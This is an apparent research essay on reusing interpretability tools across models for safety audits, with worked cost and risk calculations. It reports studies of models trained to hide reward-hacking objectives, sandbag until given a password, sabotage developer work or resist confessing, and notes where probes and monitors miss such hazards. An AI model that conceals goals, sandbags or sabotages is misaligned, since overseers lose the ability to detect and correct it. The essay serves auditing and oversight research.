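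Models can also reach their predictions by different routes. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that predictions developed very differently from layer to layer in Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Some difference between RoBERTa and the other two is expected, because RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words. All three are also small, older models.

### A signal that doesn't drive the behaviour

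A carried probe may read a property accurately although the target makes little use of what the probe reads. Usama and Chang found this with a model's information about its own correctness, but that signal was weak to begin with. The problem also arises with strong signals, for a reason that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* sets out. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without the property, and Σ the covariance of the activations around those averages. A standard linear probe is then

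w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with little noise, regardless of how much those directions affect later layers. Suppose the property shifts two coordinates equally, so Δμ = (1, 1), but the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The probe is then (0.25, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. If later layers use only the first coordinate, steering along the probe has less than a tenth of the effect of steering the same distance along Δμ. So a probe could be accurate in two models while its direction controls behaviour in only one.

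The size of this gap seems to vary between model families. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions where a change strongly affects later computation. This improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. An auditor who had worked only with Llama might therefore trust a probe's direction too much in Gemma.

Examining a probe more closely does not reliably show which features drive the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe.

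A signal may not provide a way to control a model, even if the model uses that signal. In the medical models studied in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a readable signal of failure lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along it did not correct the failures.

In an audit, the danger of false assurance is greatest when someone tries to remove a hazard. If the auditor ablates the probe's direction, the probe's output becomes constant because it depends only on that direction. This would happen even if the behaviour continued unchanged, so only a test of the behaviour can show that the hazard is gone.

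### The same effect can have another cause

An intervention can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the borrowed finding, so it matters that all six of Syed's apparent transfers failed at least one control. A similar problem appeared in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), in which Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained models further on a narrow subject and found the direction along which this had shifted the activations. They then replaced each activation's component along that direction with the original model's component.

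In a Llama and a Qwen model, this improved predictions of ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting to the narrow subject. In Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions slightly worse, but replacing the component along control directions did too. Minder and colleagues think the extra training had changed Gemma so much that restoring any part of the old activations disrupted it.

Random vectors can have almost no effect simply because later layers barely use them. A borrowed direction that outperforms only random vectors might therefore owe its effect to lying among the directions that the model uses, and not to the concept that the auditor has in mind. One study used a stricter control, the difference between activations at two random positions in real text, which probably lies among those directions.

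Agreement between two models' answers can mislead in the same way, since attribution fidelity between open and closed models is only moderate. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but they gave different reasons. When the researchers raised the employee's education level and length of service, the two models' answers diverged. Five other models had to predict a model's new answer. All five were right after reading that model's own explanation and wrong after reading the other model's.

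Matching answers are still some evidence of similar circuits. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared how individual models answered the same factual questions briefly and at length. A model used more similar circuits for the two answers when both were right than when only one was. However, these comparisons were within models, where similar circuits are more to be expected than between models.

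### A mechanism that the source model lacks

The target may also contain a mechanism that the source lacks, and studying the source would not reveal it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared pairs of models directly to look for such mechanisms.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. Researchers run both models on the same text and collect a pair of activation vectors, x_A and x_B. From the pair, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths z, nearly all zero, and uses it to reconstruct both vectors:

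x_A ≈ D_A z

x_B ≈ D_B z

D_A and D_B are dictionaries of directions, one for each model. Each feature has a direction in both. If its direction is long in D_A and very short in D_B, the feature belongs mostly to model A.

An ordinary crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models accurately, which favours features that help with both, so it tends to miss features specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides its features into three parts, z_A, z_B and z_S. It reconstructs model A from z_A and the shared part z_S, and model B from z_B and z_S. A feature in z_A can't contribute to reconstructing model B, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

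The researchers trained this crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using web pages and chats. It had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers matched stretches of text and paired the activations at the last token of each. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the activation for "1989" is paired with the one for "9".

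To check that the shared features corresponded, the researchers used them to transfer a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, from Llama to Qwen. They had found the vector in Llama without the crosscoder, and its highest cosine similarity with any of Llama's feature directions was only 0.38. They averaged the Qwen directions of the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to the vector, giving closer features more weight, and rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Steering Qwen with it produced sycophantic replies much like those of the steered Llama. This suggests that an auditor could reuse some findings about sycophancy, although a comparison of sample replies is weaker evidence than the recovery scores for refusal.

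Some features were found in only one model. One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something close to propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they steered the opposite way. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and accusations that China traps other countries in debt. Llama had a reserved feature for American exceptionalism, which turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, the party feature and the exceptionalism feature each strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other.

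A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B found a feature in GPT-OSS for refusing copyright requests. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering the opposite way stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. The comparison also found a party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism.

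An auditor who looked in Qwen only for features known from Llama could miss a mechanism that censors Qwen's answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for the Chinese Communist Party's views with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, though Llama may still represent those views in another way.

**Testing whether a feature is exclusive.** They tested this claim with a score from 1 to 5. They fitted a separate linear map between the models, carried the feature's direction through it, and steered both models at increasing strengths on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical:

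exclusivity = 6 − similarity

All the political features described above and the copyright feature scored 5, but a poor map can also produce that score. For example, one feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its carried version made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". This feature also counts as fully exclusive, though it is hard to believe that Qwen can't represent islands.

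The crosscoder fills 6,554 reserved places for each model however few real differences there are, so a feature's presence in a reserved list is not evidence that the models behave differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Some of the false positives were concepts both models shared, and others matched no known concept. In the real models, most features in the reserved lists did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

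They argue that an audit should accept false positives, because missing a hazard is worse than checking a harmless feature. But the method also misses features. The main party feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the share of reserved features. The exceptionalism feature appeared in four runs, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. Each comparison also covered just one layer per model. An auditor who ran a crosscoder once and found no hazard exclusive to one model would still have little reason to rule one out.

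### Do the findings that transfer include the ones an audit needs?

The mechanisms known to recur across models, such as induction heads and refusal directions, are mostly ones that training encourages in nearly every chat model. But an audit often looks for the effects of one developer's choices, such as including unusual data or rewarding the wrong behaviour. Other developers' training may not encourage the same mechanism. The success rate of published transfers could therefore be a poor guide to whether findings about the most important hazards will transfer.

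This selection problem affects the risk calculation, which depends on the chance of transfer when the hazard is present. Suppose probes for common concepts transfer 90% of the time, but a probe for a peculiar hazard transfers only 20% of the time. An auditor who used the 90% figure would report a remaining risk of 2.1%, when the true risk was 8.4%.

This argument has a limit, though, because a behaviour unique to one model can still depend on concepts that many models share. A model with an unusual loyalty to one government still relies on ordinary concepts of countries and policies. Good tools for detecting those concepts may help an auditor find the loyalty, even though no other model has it.

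### Audits of planted hazards

Researchers can test these arguments on models in which they have planted a hazard. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four auditing teams uncovered the hidden objective. Their tools included an SAE trained on the model's own training documents.

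Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, replicated an earlier model using Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting the original model to write the user's next message had revealed information about its objective in 1.2% of samples, and prompting it to describe the assistant from outside had done so in 11.4%. Both rates were nearly zero in the new model. The two models were also trained differently, so the change of base model may not explain the drop. An auditor who relied on those prompts because they had worked before would have found almost nothing.

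The replication also tested an SAE trained on the unmodified Llama. One of its features was active when the new model exploited the reward model's flaws, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The SAE still picked up something useful in the new model, but the feature's meaning had changed. An auditor who trusted a label from the unmodified model could have dismissed the feature as a sign of scientific content.

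Borrowed SAEs had mixed results in a larger test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B and gave an AI agent different tools to find them. One variant was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone asked about specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs without an SAE and eight of 16 with one, because the SAE drew its attention to features for regulation and criticism of government. This supports the idea that tools for common concepts can help find a peculiar behaviour, but the SAE gave little benefit across the whole benchmark.

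How much the tools that use a model's internals helped depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour:

- In models that had learned it from documents describing it, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- In models that had learned it from example conversations, they made almost no difference.
- In models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by about four percentage points, whichever way the model had learned the behaviour.

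One tool, which added a direction for honesty, did more harm than good. It often made models output false confessions of misalignment. The agent followed these false leads and found the real behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% without the tool. False alarms like these can therefore lead to false assurance about the actual hazard.

### Are planted hazards too easy to find?

A method that finds a planted hazard may still miss a natural one. Minder and colleagues compared 33 narrowly trained models, built from seven base models of up to 32 billion parameters, with their original versions. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web pages, then translated it into words and used it to steer the models' output. The results often revealed the subject of the training. In one case, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced text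 about cakes when asked for a joke.

An AI agent that could see these results identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, and adding one unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject weakened the trace considerably. A tool that finds a planted hazard may therefore be detecting the effects of narrow training, and could miss a similar hazard that a model learned from varied data.

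In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models of about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. Their tools included activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating a trained model's answers.

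The ranking of training methods also changed between the two base models in some cases. Szablewski and colleagues warn that a technique tested on one base model needs testing on others before anyone assumes it generalises. An auditor therefore can't assume the 90% detection rate in the risk calculation either. If the true rate were 16.3%, the risk would be 8.9% after a native probe raised no alarm.

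Planted hazards are not always easier to find, however. Szablewski and colleagues found that adding unrelated training data made habits harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of the same models and found that a habit was easier to read from the activations when the model had kept more of its general knowledge. They also planted biases in medical models. Race bias was easier to read in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to read in those that had kept more of their chat quality. Nobody yet knows how far to adjust a score on planted hazards for natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over at all.

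The same difficulty has arisen in other audits, for hazards closer to what developers worry about. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that probes and SAEs were useful in that game but fragile, and could produce false negatives. The models in the game hid their abilities until they received a password, which may not be how the behaviour would arise naturally.

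In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, to sabotage Anthropic's own work and left two benign. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly, while the auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. The audit relied on behaviour, not internals, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. They mostly behaved normally on unrelated tasks, so catching them depended on testing them in settings like the one where they caused harm. A probe borrowed from another model would have the same limitation, because it can't detect a mechanism that the test prompts never activate.

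None of these audits tests the selection problem directly, because their tools came from the target itself or from the model that researchers modified to create it. A direct test could, for example, plant a hazard in a Qwen model and search for it with tools from a Llama model that lacks it. Until someone runs such a test, an even chance of transfer is only a guess, and it may be too optimistic for a hazard found in only one model.

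## How much could reuse save an auditor, and which checks does it need?

An auditor with white-box access can test whether a borrowed finding holds in the target model, but the test takes time and labelled examples. If it needs nearly as much of both as a fresh search, borrowing saves little, as is often the case for a single probe or steering direction. Reuse helps more when a fresh search would take a lot of time or labelled examples, or when the borrowed finding only changes where the auditor looks first.

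### What an audit costs

Auditing a model's internals mainly requires compute to locate a mechanism, labelled data, the training of tools such as SAEs, expert time and validation. The experiments on transfer give figures for some of these.

| Cost | What researchers used | What reuse could save |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a mechanism | 3 depths at 5 strengths per model (Armstrong and colleagues) | Part of the search |
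| Labelled data | 50 labelled questions for a correctness direction (Armstrong and colleagues) | About 25 labelled questions |
| Training an SAE | 8 billion tokens for one layer (Paulo and Belrose) | Up to half the training compute (Chen, Merullo and colleagues) |
| Expert time | Seldom reported | Unknown |
| Validation | Seldom reported in hours | Nothing, since a borrowed finding needs more of it |

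Expert time is hard to estimate because interpretability papers rarely report how many hours the work took. The closest figures are staffing plans for whole assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. Their work covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, so that figure is a poor guide to how much expert time an interpretability audit would take.

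Training an SAE usually takes the most compute. Running a model on text takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so passing eight billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, which might sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 780 hours for this, before any training of the SAE itself. An auditor who only needs a middle layer can stop each run there and save about half of that time.

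An auditor may not have to pay for compute. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will cover the compute for a six-week assessment, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for its staff's work. Under terms like these, staff time is the auditor's scarcest resource.

### Locating a mechanism with fewer runs

An auditor can use activation patching to find which attention heads a behaviour depends on. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant respect, such as a harmful request and a harmless one in similar words. They then run the model on one prompt, replacing a single head's output with its output from the other prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for each head and each pair. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, so 100 pairs take 512,000 runs.

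If a finding from another model points to one fifth of the depth, the auditor can search 16 layers instead of 80. That leaves 1,024 heads and 102,400 runs, a cut of 80%. (A band this narrow would often miss the mechanism, given how much the working depth varies between models.)

The full search takes little compute when prompts are short. By the same arithmetic, 512,000 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100-token prompts take about five chip-hours, so the band's 80% cut saves about four. The saving matters more for long inputs. If each prompt were a 10,000-token agent transcript, the full search would take at least 500 chip-hours.

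Attribution patching makes even that search cheap. It estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient instead of carrying the replacement out:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the head's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the other prompt, and m measures the answer, for instance as a log-odds. The gradient ∂m/∂a gives how fast m changes with each entry of a. Suppose a head's output has two entries and changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1), a difference of (2, −1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated effect on m is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

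One backward pass through the model, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every head at once. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 100 pairs take the equivalent of 400 forward passes. Searching the whole model this way takes less than a two-hundredth of the compute needed to patch every head in the borrowed band.

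Attribution patching assumes that the answer changes in a straight line, so its estimate can be badly wrong where the response has levelled off. Suppose a model's probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one head raises x from −6 to 6. Undoing that head's contribution would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at x = 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03, and the head looks almost irrelevant. Measuring the answer as log-odds would avoid the problem in this example, but attention weights inside the model level off in the same way.

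The auditor should therefore check the estimates with real patching. Patching the 50 highest-scoring heads takes 5,000 runs and removes false alarms. Patching 100 heads chosen at random from the rest takes another 10,000 runs and helps estimate how many important heads were missed. The whole procedure takes about 15,400 runs, or 3% of the full search, and covers every layer.

Reuse could therefore save the most on labels and expert time. Experts have to write prompts that isolate the concern, decide what a head or direction represents, and think of other explanations to rule out. Much of that work doesn't depend on the model. For example, the harmful and benign prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan matched for wording would work in any chat model that handles English. Labels that describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly, don't carry over, so the auditor has to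 collect those again.

### When does borrowing pay?

Let N be the cost of a fresh search in the target, V the cost of validating the borrowed finding there, and p the chance that the finding passes. An auditor who tries the borrowed finding first always pays V, and also pays N if it fails:

expected cost = V + (1 − p)N

This is lower than N when

V < pN

Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh search takes 100 hours and validating a reused finding takes 15. If the finding has a 60% chance of passing, the expected time is 15 + 0.4 × 100 = 55 hours, which saves 45. If the chance is 10%, the expected time is 15 + 0.9 × 100 = 105 hours, five more than the fresh search. Reuse breaks even when the chance of passing equals validation time divided by search time, here 15%. A refusal direction has a high chance of passing, but a fresh search for one takes very little time. A search for an unusual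 hazard may take much longer, but researchers haven't measured how likely a reused finding is to pass.

The answer also depends on what counts as passing. If the tool passes only by finding the hazard itself, and the hazard has a 10% chance of being present, as in the earlier risk calculation, then real discoveries can't happen more than 10% of the time, however well the tool transfers. By the figures above, borrowing would then lose time on average. If the tool instead passes by detecting known examples in the target, then p is the chance of transfer. After such a pass, if the tool finds nothing, the auditor can treat that as some evidence that the hazard is absent, without repeating the search. So the case for borrowing a hazard detector depends on having known examples in the target.

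A borrowed finding can also pass although it is wrong. If this happens with a probability q above that for a fresh search, and each such mistake costs L, the expected saving is

pN − V − qL

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, the saving of 45 hours disappears once a mistake does harm equivalent to more than 900 hours of work. The harm could easily exceed that if the audit informs the release of a frontier model.

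Validation takes less time per tool when an auditor borrows several tools from one source. Suppose 10 of the 15 hours go into fitting a map between the models, which all the tools can share, and five go into checking each tool. With ten tools, validation takes six hours per tool, and the break-even chance falls from 15% to 6%. However, any faults in the map affect every tool, so they may all fail together.

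Borrowing a finding adds almost no work when it only changes the order of a search. An auditor who plans to test ten depths can start with the one that worked in another model. They would have tested that depth anyway, so V is close to zero and borrowing is worthwhile even with a small chance of success. It saves work only if the auditor finds the mechanism early, because a negative result still requires testing all ten depths.

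### Who could run the checks in late 2026?

The validation described so far needs the target's activations, which few outsiders have. Some developers have started to let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

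The table sets out what the published terms imply for an auditor who wants to fit a map or train a native probe.

| Auditor | Relevant access | Could they fit a map or train a native probe? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | If that access extends to activations |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Yes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, with tools and compute for its own tests | Possibly |
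| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, and monitoring records | Not from samples alone |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, and some of its own tools | If those tools can read activations |
| Outsider with an API | Text, and log-probabilities for some models | No |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the clearest case. It will publish findings, but its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. So the assessor best placed to test a borrowed finding may not be the one the public can rely on most for an independent verdict.

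A developer is unlikely to let a closed model's activations leave its premises, so an auditor who wants to fit a map would probably have to bring the open model to the developer. This should be feasible because open weights are public, but it is best arranged before a short assessment begins.

Conversations with staff could help more than a map. A developer's own researchers may already have found the relevant features in the target, or know which probes failed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must approve which employees Apollo can talk to freely. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.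 A finding from the developer's staff would therefore also need validation, though it should be more likely to pass than a finding from another company's model.

Publication rules limit what other auditors can reuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If similar rules kept an auditor from publishing the layers, prompts and controls it used to find a mechanism in a closed model, outsiders couldn't look for that mechanism in other models.

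Future assessments may require more. In October 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposed how developers could work with METR to produce public evidence. One part concerns whether training might suppress the signs of worse misalignment, and tools that read a model's internals could help answer that question. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But requiring an audit doesn't in itself give the auditor access to activations.

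### Why access is not enough

More access would not settle what an auditor should conclude from a probe that detects nothing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that companies have promised access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

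Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game those benchmarks. These concerns apply to evaluation in general, but strongly to borrowed probes, because their accuracy in the target model is unknown until someone measures it.

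### Testing a borrowed finding

Suppose an auditor has a probe that detects when a Llama model deliberately sabotages code, and wants to use it on a closed model inside a developer's offices. The auditor should treat the probe's success in Llama as a reason to test it on the closed model, and write down in advance what result would count as failure. A prediction that specifies the prompts, the layers and the minimum accuracy is better than "the closed model represents sabotage somewhere in its middle layers", which is too vague to disprove.

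Deciding this in advance matters because a search over many settings will find apparent successes by chance. If an auditor tried ten layers at five strengths each, and each of the 50 combinations had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or three would pass on average even if the finding were false. The auditor can avoid this by testing the chosen layer and strength once on new examples, as Zavattari and colleagues did.

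The auditor then tests the probe on a **known positive**, a case where the target is certainly committing sabotage. One way is to train a copy of the target to sabotage code, as Treutlein and colleagues did with Claude, but this requires permission to train the model. Telling the target to sabotage a task is easier, but the probe might then detect the instruction instead of the sabotage. Showing that a refusal probe carries over to the same target confirms that the software works and the layer is reasonable, but it isn't enough, because the data used to fit the map may cover refusal and not sabotage.

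The number of examples an auditor needs depends on what they want to claim. Ten known cases of sabotage are enough to distinguish a working probe from a useless one. A probe that flags 90% of sabotage will flag at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one that flags 5% of everything will almost never flag that many. To claim a detection rate of at least 90% at the usual 95% confidence, the auditor needs 29 independent cases with no misses. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching all n cases would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. The auditor also needs harmless examples, because a probe that flags everything would catch every case of sabotage too.

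Even a perfect score applies only to sabotage like that in the examples. A planted hazard may leave stronger traces than one that arises naturally, so the auditor should report how they made the known cases.

**Specificity controls.** An auditor who steers or ablates along the probe's direction should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. One random direction is too few, since Syed found that the effect in Gemma depended on which one was drawn. With 19 random directions, a carried direction that was no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. The auditor should also try a direction carried from the wrong layer or for an unrelated concept, because a map can produce vectors that disrupt the target more than random ones do. If the probe is used for detection, the auditor should test it on harmless prompts worded like the harmful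 ones.

If the probe fails at the depth and token position that worked in the source model, the auditor should try others before giving up. If it works there, the auditor should still check some of the rest of the model, because a second mechanism could produce the same behaviour. An auditor who has labels can also train a probe directly on the target model to see whether the target contains information that the transferred probe misses.

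The report should then distinguish three outcomes. If the probe flags something, the auditor should investigate the behaviour itself before calling it sabotage. If the probe flags nothing and had detected the known cases, the result is evidence against that kind of sabotage on the prompts tested. If the probe flags nothing and had missed the known cases, the result is inconclusive. Reporting it as "no sabotage found" would be literally true but would give false assurance.

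### Comparing models from the outside

An auditor who can't carry out these checks could compare the target's answers with another model's. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this that need only API access. Both start by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

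In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The procedure then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". The other method gives all the answers to a separate "reader" model with an SAE, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. This kind of reuse is unusual because the same SAE can help examine any number of closed models without a map. The SAE describes the reader's activations, so it can detect only what appears in the text.

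Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model judged whether the behaviour applied more to model A, more to model B or to neither. They then computed two scores:

frequency = prompts where the judge picked A or B / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the judge picked the model the hypothesis names / prompts where the judge picked A or B

The first test used a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave more widely. Both methods detected the harmful advice. That hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) but identified the right model every time (an accuracy of 100%). Only the simpler method detected that the retrained model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Overall, the two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, but the simpler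 one described behaviour in more general terms. An auditor therefore gains little from the SAE here unless fine details of wording or formatting matter.

The methods also detected undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The methods can detect such changes in a closed model without the developer's help, which is an advantage over tools that need activations.

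A Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was female was a harder test. Neither method found the assumption, because few prompts could bring it out, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. They also warn that their methods need much more testing before anyone uses them as a standalone audit.

Rare hazards would be harder still. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary prompt in 10,000, 1,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of showing it even once, and a single case may not form a group. The auditor can choose prompts more likely to trigger the hazard, but only if they already suspect what it is. Comparison from outside is a good first step for finding common changes and deciding what to study, but it can't replace a validated probe for a hazard that the model rarely shows.

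### The case for native tools

An auditor who has the access to test a carried probe can usually train one in the target instead, and the labelled cases for the test make this easier. Carrying a correctness direction saved about 25 labels, but an auditor who has collected 29 known cases of sabotage, along with harmless examples, already has more than that. A carried probe still has the advantage that the auditor can use every label to test it, whereas training a native probe uses up some of them.

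Native tools become more worthwhile when an auditor returns to the same model family. Suppose the first search takes 100 hours, and the developer then releases four updated versions. If revalidating the tool takes 15 hours and it has a 90% chance of still working, each update takes 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 25 hours on average. Auditing all five versions then takes 200 hours, compared with 500 for a fresh search each time. Trying a tool borrowed from a different developer's model on each version, with the same 15-hour check but a 10% chance of success, would take 525 hours on average.

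The 90% is a guess. Further training can also change what a tool detects, as it changed the meaning of an SAE feature in the replicated auditing game. So each new version of a model needs its own known positives, even if the tool came from the previous version.

Short assessments leave little time for this kind of investment. In a six-week pilot, one full-time person has about 240 working hours, and a 100-hour search would take over 40% of them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which could let an auditor keep a set of native probes and retest them on each new version. With only six weeks, it makes more sense to borrow prompts, lists of concepts and a search order from work on open models, and use the hours saved to build and test a few probes in the target.
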